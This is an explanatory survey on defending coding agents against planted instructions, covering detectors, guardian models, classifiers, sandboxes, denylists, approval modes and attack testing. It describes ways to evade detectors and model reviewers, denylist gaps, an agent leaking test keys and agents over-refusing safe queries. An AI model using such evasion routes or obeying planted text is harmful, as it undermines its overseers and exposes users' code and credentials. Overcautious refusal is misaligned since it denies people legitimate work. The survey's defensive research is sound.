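Natural-looking text gets past the likelihood check, so the last layer tests whether a node influences the model. This is expensive, and CodeSentinel tests only a limited number of nodes, choosing those whose likelihood depends most on the surrounding code. It replaces each one with a neutral version and calculates

$$s(n) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi(X),\, \pi(X^{(n)})\big).$$

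X is the full input, X^(n) is the same input with node n neutralised, and π is the surrogate's probability distribution over the next token. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. A high score means the node has a large effect on the prediction.

A large effect doesn't prove bad intent, since a useful comment also changes what a model writes. The test can also miss planted text, because for code completion it compares predictions only at the first new token. A safe and an unsafe version of the reset route could easily begin with the same token and differ only in the query several lines later.

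### What CodeSentinel achieved

Cheng and colleagues tested six families of attack, mainly optimised fragments, misleading identifiers and decoys. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged nodes that were planted with the share of planted nodes that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. CodeSentinel averaged 0.80, and the best of three earlier tools, CodeGarrison, averaged 0.70. CodeSentinel's lowest score was 0.66, for an attack that disguises vulnerable code to evade review by a model.

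The researchers also sent original and cleaned code to three commercial models and measured how often the attacks succeeded:

| Model | Original code | Cleaned code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.11% | 7.72% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.32% | 5.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.14% | 8.28% |

Cleaning therefore prevented roughly two thirds or more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against each model. The models are small or older, so these rates are weak evidence about current flagship models.

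CodeSentinel had mixed effects on harmless code, and a team using it would face any losses whether or not anyone attacked. All the cleaned code from two sets of short programming tasks still compiled, but on one of them, MBPP, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell from 96.11% to 89.88%. On RepoBench, which uses code from real repositories, exact matches fell from 100% to 67.33%. The starting value of 100% suggests that this measure compares the results with and without cleaning, in which case cleaning changed about a third of them.

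#### Attackers who know the design

When the researchers left one attack family out while setting the thresholds, the F1 score for that family fell by 0.04 on average. It fell more for the two attacks that rely on natural-looking changes to code, from 0.80 to 0.67 for XOXO and from 0.77 to 0.63 for ITGen.

Three of the attacks tested were designed around CodeSentinel itself. One fills the code with surprising but harmless nodes to use up the limited number of influence tests. Another optimises the surrounding code so that the planted node looks less suspicious. The most effective repeats the planted text in several places, so neutralising one copy changes little because the others still steer the model.

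These attacks reduced CodeSentinel's score from 0.82 to 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 respectively. The paper calls the score F1 in one place and AUROC in another. AUROC is more likely, because the tool's overall AUROC is also 0.82. AUROC is the probability that the tool ranks a random planted node above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.62 is poor.

CodeSentinel examines one piece of context at a time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully handle reasoning across many files, triggers spread over several files, or agents that work for a long time. Coding agents routinely work across many files and for long periods, so CodeSentinel is currently better suited to code completion and single-file review than to agent work.

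### A guardian for skill documents

Another option is to keep the original text away from the agent. Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, do this for skills by adding a second model, the guardian. In the dynamic version, the agent asks the guardian questions as it works, such as how to change the title of a Word document, and the guardian answers from the skill's documentation. In the static version, the guardian rewrites each skill once before the session, and the agent reads the rewritten document.

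The guardian's prompt tells it to provide accurate technical information, code examples and workflows, but doesn't explicitly tell it to look for attacks. Fujinuma and colleagues attribute the protection to summarising, because an order to upload the document to a stranger's server is irrelevant to an answer about changing a title, so the guardian tends to leave it out.

They tested the guardian on Skill-Inject, a benchmark of planted instructions in skills, using 139 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The attacks include stealing data, deleting files and building SQL queries by joining strings, as in the password-reset example. They counted an attack as successful if the agent attempted the planted action. The guardian always used the same model as the agent.

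| Model | Measure | No guardian | Dynamic | Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks succeed | 36.0% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| | Tasks completed | 80.0% | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attacks succeed | 52.5% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| | Tasks completed | 88.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Attacks succeed | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| | Tasks completed | 72.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% |

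Both versions greatly reduced successful attacks on all three models, but lowered task completion by four to seven points on two of them. It is unclear which version worked better with Claude, because a more detailed breakdown lists only ten successful attacks for the dynamic version, which would be a rate of 7.2% rather than 12.9%.

For comparison, the researchers put 48 security rules into Claude's system prompt, which reduced the attack success rate from 36.0% to 26.6%. A warning chosen for the particular attack reduced it to 23.0%. They treat this as the most a prompt could achieve, but the warnings are rather indirect, and blunter ones might have worked better. For instance, the warning against uploading files prohibits transfers to "unapproved destinations", but the planted text presents the attacker's server as the company's own backup.

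#### What let attacks through

The dynamic guardian was weakest when the agent asked for everything at once. Attacks succeeded in 11.5% of sessions with one question, 6.2% with two and 2.9% with three or more. About 15% of questions asked for the complete documentation, which made the guardian more likely to pass on large blocks of text that still contained the planted instruction. Short skills were also vulnerable, because the planted text made up more of the document. For the calendar skill, 43% of attacks succeeded.

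The explanation is plausible, but the rates for the three numbers of questions are based on only seven, two and one successful attacks. The static guardian also receives a request for the complete documentation every time, and it did about as well overall.

Static rewriting left 17.6% of the planted instructions in place, typically those written as routine steps. The guardian has no information about the user's task at that stage, so it has little basis for deciding whether a step such as a backup belongs there. Rewriting also removed legitimate material. Skills for PowerPoint and Word lost more than half their text, and about half of the rewritten documents referred to files that the rewriting had deleted.

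The researchers then reworded the attacks by translating some skills into Spanish and Japanese and by running an automated search, which found three other ways to disguise the planted text, including presenting it as a configuration setting. They tested these wordings on 43 combinations on which the search had already done well. At least one wording succeeded in 81.4% of them without a guardian, 39.5% with the static version and 18.6% with the dynamic version. The researchers had run the search only against an unprotected agent, so an attacker who refined the wording against the guardian might do better.

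### Classifiers and false alarms

The input screen that takes the least compute is a small classifier that scores each text and blocks those above a threshold. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of these classifiers on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Liu first ran the correct tool calls without a model or attacker, so the results were certain to be harmless, and then ran them again with planted attacks.

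A classifier's score on one benchmark can be misleading. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the classifier PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. At its normal threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, including a message confirming a changed password. Because a task involves several tool results, these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of tasks.

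The best classifier, from Horizon-Labs, had trained on text resembling an agent's input. It caught 82.2% of AgentDojo attacks and all the τ-bench attacks at the same 1% rate, but only 37.7% of BIPIA attacks. Liu regards the detection rates as upper limits because all the attacks were static, and recommends testing a classifier on results from the agent it will protect.

Code repositories contain a lot of the text that confuses classifiers. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a classifier with an F1 score above 0.98 on its ordinary test flagged about a third of harmless texts on security topics. They chose difficult texts, so the usual rate should be lower, but repositories do contain such texts, for example comments that explain SQL injection to colleagues. Another classifier detected only 43.5% of attacks in code, although it detected nearly all of them in other fields.

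#### How many alarms are real

A false positive rate of a few percent sounds acceptable, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 contains an attack. This rate is an assumption for the example, not a measurement. Suppose also that the screen catches 61.5% of attacks and flags 3.6% of harmless inputs, as Prompt Guard did in Maiorano's tutor benchmark. For 100,000 inputs, the result is:

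| Input | Number | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | about 62 | about 38 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | about 3,596 | about 96,304 |

The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.615 \times 0.001}{0.615 \times 0.001 + 0.036 \times 0.999} \approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7%. A person who checked every alarm would look at about 60 to find one attack, and 38 attacks would still get through without an alarm.

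Catching more attacks would hardly help, because only 2.7% of alarms would be real even if the screen caught every attack. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 61.5% of attacks would raise that share to about 38%. The 3.6% false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from four false alarms in 111 questions. Its 95% interval is 0.9% to 7.2%, so the share of alarms that are real could be from about 0.8% to 6.4%.

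Shire and Kim report the same effect for two of their classifiers. With 999 harmless inputs for every attack, only 7.0% of one classifier's alarms and 3.8% of the other's came from real attacks, although both classifiers had looked precise when attacks were more common. A team can tolerate many false alarms if each one only triggers a quick second check, but people will probably turn the classifier off if each alarm stops the agent or interrupts a developer.

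### Scanning the code after the model writes it

Exact string matching works for finding secrets, but it isn't enough to find unsafe queries. Munir and colleagues tested three output screens on the completions their ten models had written after reading insecure comments. The screens were the static analyser Bandit, a taint analyser, and Phi-3, a small language model acting as a judge. The taint analyser follows a visitor's input through the program and reports when it reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query.

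The researchers counted how many vulnerable completions each screen flagged. They had no human-checked list, so they used the combined results of their five detectors as the reference. The three screens were among those five, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the screen under test removed from the reference.

| Screen | Missed, all detectors as reference | Missed, tested screen left out |
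|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Taint analyser | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Phi-3 as judge | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| All three together | 21.6% | 25.5% |

The judge was by far the best single screen, but it still missed about a third. Adding the two analysers helped only a little.

These rates measure agreement between detectors more than true accuracy. With all five detectors as the reference, the 21.6% that the three screens missed are completions that only the other two detectors flagged, using handwritten patterns and a search for secrets. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, and the table leaves out any weakness that all five missed. A stronger model than Phi-3 might also do better as a judge.

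Few of the ordinary tasks involved security-sensitive code, so the test provides little evidence about false positives on such code. A harder test would use reset routes that handle the visitor's input correctly. In Dhuri's experiment, where the applications involved payments and access control, every alarm from the automatic checkers was false.

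## Enforcing the rule outside the model

A screen has to classify text or code as dangerous or safe, and it can make mistakes. An enforced control avoids this step by fixing in advance which commands, files and network addresses an agent can use. But it can only enforce rules that can be expressed as limits on these, and most of the security rules in rules files can't be.

### How many written rules have a matching control

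Yan measured this for Claude Code, using the 870 security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A built-in control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and who must approve it. Controls did not count if they would also block many safe actions or if they required the developer to write code.

The result depends on how strictly one applies this standard. The language model that sorted the rules found a match for 16.6% of them. Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 segments and settled their disagreements. By their stricter reading, 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% interval 2.6 to 6.7%). The model tended to count a control as a match whenever a rule named a command or a file path, even if the control couldn't express the rest of the rule.

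These percentages may not hold for large, established projects, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, and 58% of the repositories had no stars. On another collection of CLAUDE.md files, the model's estimate was 25.1% instead of 16.6%. The percentages also leave out the security rules that the word search missed, about a third of the total, and nobody knows whether those have matching controls equally often. Yan did not check whether a repository had switched a control on, or whether the team enforced the rule in some other way.

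The model labelled each rule without a match with a possible reason. According to these labels, a small added program could check about half of all 870 rules, a fifth needed open-ended judgement, and 11% depended on information unavailable to the platform, such as whether somebody had given approval. No human checked the labels. If they are roughly right, a team willing to write some code can enforce far more than 4% of its rules.

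### Two rules worked through

The instruction "Never run npm publish" forbids a command that uploads a JavaScript package to a public registry. A permission rule in Claude Code can deny exactly this command, and the client program checks the rule before the command runs. If the instruction were instead to publish only when making a release, a deny rule would also block releases, because a command pattern can't detect whether a release is under way. The team could instead have the client ask a person to approve each publish command.

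Even the exact match covers only one command, and other tools can also publish a package. To prevent publication altogether, a team can keep the registry's access token away from the agent.

A permission rule cannot enforce the instruction "Never put customer secrets in logs", because the agent writes an ordinary logging line in a file it is allowed to edit, and the secret reaches the log only later, when the program runs. Added code can enforce part of the instruction. For example, a scanner can search for strings in the format of known access keys, and the logging library can mask fields with names such as "password". But a customer may also type a secret into a free-text message, and a person or a model has to judge whether that has happened.

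The rule about parameterised queries from the password-reset example also concerns what the code contains, so no permission setting covers it. Yan says a similar rule, against a risky JavaScript function, needs a linter, a program that searches source code for forbidden patterns.

### What each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rule | A listed command, file path or web domain | Another command has the same effect |
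| File sandbox | Access to files outside the permitted folders | The agent damages files inside the project |
| Network sandbox | Connections to unapproved addresses | The agent sends data to an approved address |
| Protected configuration files | The agent changing its own rules and permissions | The file was already poisoned |
| Human approval | Whatever the reviewer notices | The reviewer approves without reading |

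Permission rules compare the agent's request with a pattern before anything runs. A permitted command can then start other programs that the agent's software doesn't monitor. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends limits in the operating system, which apply to every program started inside the sandbox.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, treats three limits on coding agents as mandatory. Restricting network access makes it harder to send out stolen keys or give an attacker remote control. Blocking writes outside the project folder protects files that the machine runs automatically, such as the script that runs when a terminal session starts. Blocking all changes to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the project, protects the other limits. This third limit would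 have stopped the attack in which planted text made GitHub Copilot turn on automatic approval of its own actions.

The guidance recommends several more limits, including blocking reads outside the project, running the sandbox in a virtual machine and keeping passwords out of the agent's environment. Network limits reduce the need to block reads because they stop the agent from sending stolen data out. They work less well if the agent can access a public site such as GitHub, where an attacker can read what it posts.

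For everyday use, NVIDIA suggests an order for deciding on each request:

1. Company-wide prohibitions on sensitive files come first, and no user can override them.
2. The agent may read and write freely inside the project, except for configuration files.
3. Specific exceptions allow access that a task needs, such as reading one particular key.
4. The software refuses everything else unless a person approves that single action.

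A team can easily believe that a limit is on when it isn't. In Claude Code, a list of permitted network domains blocks nothing unless the team also turns on a stricter setting. Yan found this when checking the study's own reference table, which had also wrongly listed a setting that grants access to extra folders as one that restricts access. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 coding agents. It confirmed 205 of the 400 possible combinations, and about half of those were off by default.

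### What the limits cost

Zhu and colleagues also measured security and lost work together. They gave six agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot, 23 coding tasks in projects that contained misleading text or malicious resources. All six agents ran on the same model, GLM-5.2. Separate programs checked whether each agent had finished the task and whether the attack had taken effect.

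| Limit | Attacks succeed without it | Attacks succeed with it | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 points |

Both limits stopped nearly all the attacks but also kept the agents from completing many legitimate tasks. Legitimate work and attacks often need the same capability, so an agent that can't download a library can't finish a task that requires it. Read-only mode is a particularly poor trade-off for coding, which mostly consists of changing files, though it may suit a task such as reviewing someone else's code. Lists of permitted commands also reduced the harm from attacks, with only a small loss of completed tasks. The products normally run on other models, so the attack rates could be quite different in ordinary use.

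Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured in more detail how much such restrictions hinder agents. They ran 12 models in coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 terminal tasks, without any attacks. In the strictest condition, the operating system allowed connections only to listed network addresses, made most of the file system read-only and withheld administrator rights.

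Under the policy, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. The policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible, which accounts for up to 7.9 points of any model's loss. A few of the benchmark's tests also rejected valid solutions, so the true losses are slightly smaller.

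For two of the models, separate results show how much of the loss came from removing administrator rights alone. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% without these rights, and to 53.9% under the full policy. Grok 4.5 did slightly better under the full policy than when it lost only its administrator rights. The network and file limits may therefore reduce success rates only slightly in companies where agents already run as ordinary users. This loss is smaller than the 24.5 points that Zhu and colleagues report for network isolation, perhaps because the agents here could still reach a list of approved addresses.

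Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when an action failed. Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong solution, rather than runs that stopped early. Describing the restrictions in the prompt, as Codex does when it sends its model a list of writable folders, might prevent some of this wasted effort, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test this.

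### Lists of forbidden commands

Many projects rely on a denylist, a list of commands the agent must not run. Yan mentions a finding from Rashidi's review that "shipped" denylists are 69.0 to 98.6% fragile. The original study, *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), mainly concerns lists that developers wrote for their own projects, not lists that vendors ship. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 of these developer-written lists from GitHub.

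They examined seven operations on files, such as reading, deleting and copying. A language model suggested which programs on a standard Linux machine could perform each operation, and a sandbox ran every suggestion to confirm it. A list counted as fragile for an operation if it blocked one way of performing it but missed another. The share of fragile lists ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. These are minimum figures, because the model may have overlooked some programs.

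One gap is enough to make a list fragile by this definition, so the percentages don't measure how often an attack would succeed. But the gaps are cheap to find, since the whole study cost $25 in model fees. They are also hard to close. To block file reading completely, a list would need 217 more commands on average, and developers often can't add them all because many also have ordinary uses.

Vendors' lists can have gaps too. Chen and Lin found one in a list that Claude Code uses to decide which commands need a closer check, and reported it to Anthropic.

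Denylists are still worth having as an extra layer. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, they reduced the harm from attacks, and the agents even completed slightly more tasks. Planted text written without a particular list in mind will often use a common command, which the list probably contains. But an attacker who has read the list can choose a command that isn't on it, and many projects publish their lists with their code. The gate in Dhuri's experiment had the same weakness. A file sandbox doesn't, because it protects the file whatever command the agent uses.

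### Approval by a person or by a model

Agents usually ask the user before running a command that is on neither a forbidden nor a permitted list. Chen and Lin cite figures from Anthropic that users accept 93% of these requests, and take this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The number alone doesn't establish that, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would accept most of them too. The share of harmful requests that people accept would be better evidence. Fatigue is still a plausible risk, and NVIDIA advises using approval only as a rare fallback and asking again for each action, so that one approval doesn't cover later ones.

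Switching off approval altogether is dangerous. When Zhu and colleagues turned on automatic approval, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, although the agents also completed more tasks. These were automated trials, so the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how well people review requests.

Some products now offer a compromise in which a model screens each command and a person reviews only those it flags as risky. As of 12 November 2026, this "auto" mode is the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started from scripts still begin in manual mode.

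Fatigue doesn't affect a model's reviews, but an attacker can try to influence them. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute demonstrated that instructions planted in an open-source library could get an attacker's program past this kind of review in both Claude Code and Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The researchers contacted both companies, but the article includes no reply from either.

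Automatic review is therefore only partly an enforced control. The agent's software enforces the verdict, but the verdict comes from a model that can misclassify its input. A sandbox around the agent would still limit the damage from a wrong verdict.

### Testing whether a rules file asks for too much

A team that imports a rules file also needs to know which permissions the file's instructions require. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, test this by taking permissions away. Suppose a developer wants to rename a function, and the rules file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server. Aletheia works as follows:

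1. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. Here they are to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server.
2. An agent does the task in a sandbox that grants all of them.
3. The agent starts again from the original project with one permission missing, and repeats this for each permission. The rules file stays the same throughout.
4. Tests that the team wrote independently of the file check every result.

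A permission p is unnecessary for the task if

$$\text{Pass}(Y)\ \wedge\ \text{Pass}(Y^{-p})\ \wedge\ A(C^{-p}) \subsetneq A(C).$$

Y is the agent's finished work with the full set of permissions C, and Y⁻ᵖ is its work without permission p. "Pass" means the work passes the tests. A is the set of operations the sandbox allows, and the last condition requires this set to shrink when p is removed. If it didn't shrink, the comparison would be meaningless. This would happen, for example, if the agent could still read the archive through a permission for the whole folder.

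Aletheia flagged all 314 poisoned rules files from AIShellJack and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing each harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost about $0.22. Calling an upload a compulsory first step doesn't help the attacker, because the tests check only the renamed function.

The evaluation used one model and one task, renaming a function, which needs hardly any permissions. On a harder task, an agent might fail for reasons unrelated to the permission it lost, and Aletheia would then miss an unnecessary request. An unnecessary permission also doesn't prove malice, since a file may describe a deployment step that the task doesn't need. The translating model in the first step reads the attacker's text and could overlook a disguised request. Shi and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to their method. Aletheia would also miss the comment in the tutorial's helper file, because an unsafe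 query needs no extra permission.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Unlike the controls described so far, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) changes the agent's design so that planted text can't determine the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes two models, a planner and a quarantined model. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools, so it can only return values for the program to use.

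Suppose a developer asks for a summary of an error log to be posted in the team's chat. The planner writes a program that reads the log, has the quarantined model summarise it and posts the result. A line planted in the log can't add an upload to this program. But if the log contains an access key, the quarantined model might copy the key into the summary, and the program would post it. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the tags against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

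*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that planted text can still make an answer wrong. In the example, the planted text could make the summary blame the wrong service. The paper also shows that tags that track only the data are not enough for every program, because a program may choose its next step based on an untrusted value.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an ordinary agent's, while Davidovich and colleagues say it performs several percentage points worse and uses 2.8 times as many tokens.

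The drawbacks could well be greater for coding, because a coding agent usually decides what to do next after reading a file or an error message, and CaMeL's planner never reads that text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write branches for the possible situations before the agent has seen anything, and making this practical took as much engineering as building a conventional agent of this kind.

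For the password-reset route, CaMeL would prevent the tutorial's comment from starting an upload of the developer's keys, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the unsafe query. If the quarantined model reads the helper file and writes the route, the unsafe code is a wrong answer, which the program then saves in the intended file.

### Turning prose into checks

A control has to examine the code to catch an unsafe query. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) generates such checks from a rules file. A language model rewrites each instruction to make sense without the surrounding headings, then sorts it by what the check must examine. Rules about commands become small wrapper programs that can refuse a command. Rules about code become searches of the syntax tree, and rules about structure become checks on dependencies between parts of the project. If a rule needs judgement, a model issues a warning but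 doesn't block anything. Developers can read and edit the generated checks before using them.

Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using rules files that a model compiled from the projects' documentation. The table compares an agent that only had the rules file in its prompt with agents that also received up to five rounds of feedback, either from a second model or from the generated checks.

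| Feedback | Final code breaks no rule | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Second model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Generated checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures are biased in favour of ContextCov, because the checks that measured compliance had also given its agent feedback. The checks also reported false violations. When people reviewed 384 violations reported in existing code, about one in six was not real. The bug-fixing results come from the benchmark's own tests and are better evidence that the checks did no harm. The agent solved 13 more tasks with ContextCov than with the prompt alone, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031).

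ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. If a file says to use one package manager, ContextCov blocks the others throughout the project, even if the rule was meant for only one folder. Sharma thinks this usefully pushes people to write clearer rules, but it can also turn a vague sentence into an obstacle, much as Codex CLI did with the idempotency rule in Dhuri's experiment. ContextCov is meant for well-intentioned agents and assumes that nobody has tampered with the rules file.

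*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translates general access rules, such as "nurses are allowed to read prescriptions", into code for Open Policy Agent, a program that answers requests with "allow" or "deny". Of 485 rules, the system accepted 389 as clear enough, and 371 of those produced code that compiled. In tests that the system wrote itself, this code refused 98.9% of forbidden requests and allowed 82.2% of permitted ones.

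The high score for refusals means little on its own, because the generated code refuses everything by default and a policy that never allowed anything would score 100%. Only 305 policies, or 63% of the original rules, passed the test for a permitted request. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to the generated tests rather than to the policies. Since the same system writes both, it could also misread a rule the same way in each, so that a wrong policy passes its test. A person who knows what the rule means should therefore write at least some of the tests.

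A generated check could enforce the rule about parameterised queries if the project's server refused to merge code that failed the check. A sandbox doesn't stop an agent from writing insecure code or a team from merging it, and NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes manipulated output. The check will still miss some unsafe queries, as Bandit and the taint analyser did in the tests by Munir and colleagues. If one of these queries reaches the live site, limits in the database, such as the query rewriting that Pedro and colleagues proposed, can restrict what a visitor can see.

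## Testing whether a constraint holds

A team that has written the rule about parameterised queries, and perhaps added a check on merged code, still has to test whether they work in its own project. Published attack rates can't show this, because they come from other models, rules and code. The team should test first without an attacker, then with static attacks, and finally with adaptive attacks, which take the most effort. If the agent often breaks the rule when nobody attacks, the team can fix that before testing any attacks.

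### Turning the rule into a recorded event

The tester first needs a forbidden outcome that software can record without asking the model. For the password-reset route, the tester can wrap the database connection so that it logs each command separately from the values supplied with it. The test then submits an email address containing a unique marker word. If the marker appears inside the command, the agent broke the rule. If the route crashes before it reaches the database, the run counts as unfinished, not as a pass. For a rule against sending out access keys, the test could record whether a fake key arrives at a test address.

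An agent's own report doesn't prove what happened, and searching it for set phrases is unreliable. Dhuri's automatic search for cases where agents had asked a person before a destructive step found only 7 of the 28 he eventually confirmed. Phrase searches can also overcount. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack gave higher success rates than using a model as a judge.

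Some rules, such as a tutor's rule against giving away half the answer, need a judge. A person who doesn't know which condition each answer came from should then check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

### Conditions and isolation

To measure the effect of the text alone, the tester has to switch off the enforced controls. This is safe only in an isolated environment with fake credentials and network access limited to the model's provider and dummy services. The dummy services should accept forbidden requests and log them. If the environment blocked an upload, the tester couldn't tell whether the agent would have completed it.

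Isolation is easy to get wrong. Dhuri's test software left real access keys for four model providers in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all four. He also forgot to set the model for Codex CLI, which then ran on a different model than he had planned. He found this in the session logs, so a tester should record which model actually ran.

| Text given to the agent | Controls off | Controls on |
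|---|---|---|
| No rule | How often the agent breaks the limit anyway | What the controls stop on their own |
| Neutral text of equal length | Whether extra text changes behaviour | Optional |
| The rule | What the rule adds | What the finished system lets through |

The "controls off" column is essential for judging the rule, but Dhuri's study lacked two of that column's three cells for most boundaries. The runs should also be in random order, so that a change on the provider's servers doesn't affect only one condition.

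### How many runs

Suppose the agent follows the rule in all 15 runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 15 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁵. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18.$$

Zero failures in 15 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. Dhuri gives 22% for the same count because his interval is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% at each end. A team needs 59 runs without a failure to bring the one-sided bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs gives a good approximation of this bound.

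The calculation assumes independent runs. Fifteen runs on one application mostly provide information about that application, so it is better to spread them over many applications. Dhuri's analysis resampled whole applications so that one difficult application wouldn't count several times.

Comparing two conditions takes more runs. A team needs roughly 430 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failures from 10% to 5%. Detecting a drop from 50% to 25% takes fewer than 60 per condition. A team with a small budget should therefore choose tasks on which the agent often breaks the limit when the rule is absent.

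### Static attacks

Next, the tester puts attack texts chosen in advance, for example from published collections, wherever a real attacker could write. For the reset route, this is the comment in the copied helper file. Each poisoned file needs a matching copy with a harmless comment of similar length, so that any difference in results comes from the instruction and not from the surrounding code.

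The team also needs to run the same attacks without the rule. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence. Any defence added to that model, even one that did nothing, would have shown a 0% attack success rate. An adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. Static and adaptive results often differ this much, so a good static result is only a reason to go on to the next stage.

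### Adaptive attacks with a stated budget

Before an adaptive attack starts, the tester should write down which model or person will revise the attack texts, what the attacker can see, and how many attempts each target gets.

Nasr and colleagues allowed their automatic search up to 800 attempts per scenario and found that it usually levelled off after 100 to 200. Stopping there can be too early for some models, since Gemini 4 Argon's resistance was still falling between 150 and 320 attempts.

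An attacker may know the model's internals, the probabilities it assigns to each output, or only the output itself. Someone attacking a rented coding agent usually sees only the output. A test should still give the attacker the text of the rule, because people can often extract system prompts and many rules files are public. Nasr and colleagues gave one of their attacking models the methods section of the paper on each defence. Seeing the target's reasoning during the attack can also help. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker read it, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts fell from 73% to 61%.

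A yes-or-no result does little to guide a search for attacks, so Kurakin and colleagues gave partial credit for calling the right tool with the wrong values, but didn't count this as a successful attack. The search score should be separate from the definition of success because a search will exploit any weakness in its score. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their attackers had learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

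The tester has to run the search separately against the agent with the rule and the agent without it, with the same budget for each. If the tester refines the attack texts against the agent without the rule and then reuses them on the agent with it, the test covers only static attacks on the rule.

### Completed work and false refusals

An agent that refuses every task never breaks the rule, so He et al. report two measures of useful work alongside the attack success rate. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task. An agent that spots the planted comment but never writes the reset route fails on this measure. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack.

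The tester should also count the attacked runs in which the agent both completed the task and kept to the rule. If the agent completes the task in 80% of runs and keeps to the rule in 80%, the share of runs in which it does both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

A defence that stops attacks can also interfere with ordinary work. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adding the classifier PIGuard to Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the success rate of static attacks from 30% to 0%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

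Measuring false refusals requires harmless tasks that resemble forbidden ones. Eight of the 31 false alarms in Dhuri's study came from queries that inserted fixed text, such as a list of columns, and passed every value separately. These queries are safe, so an agent that refuses to write them is applying the rule too broadly. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of false refusals matters.

### One attempt or a hundred

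If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

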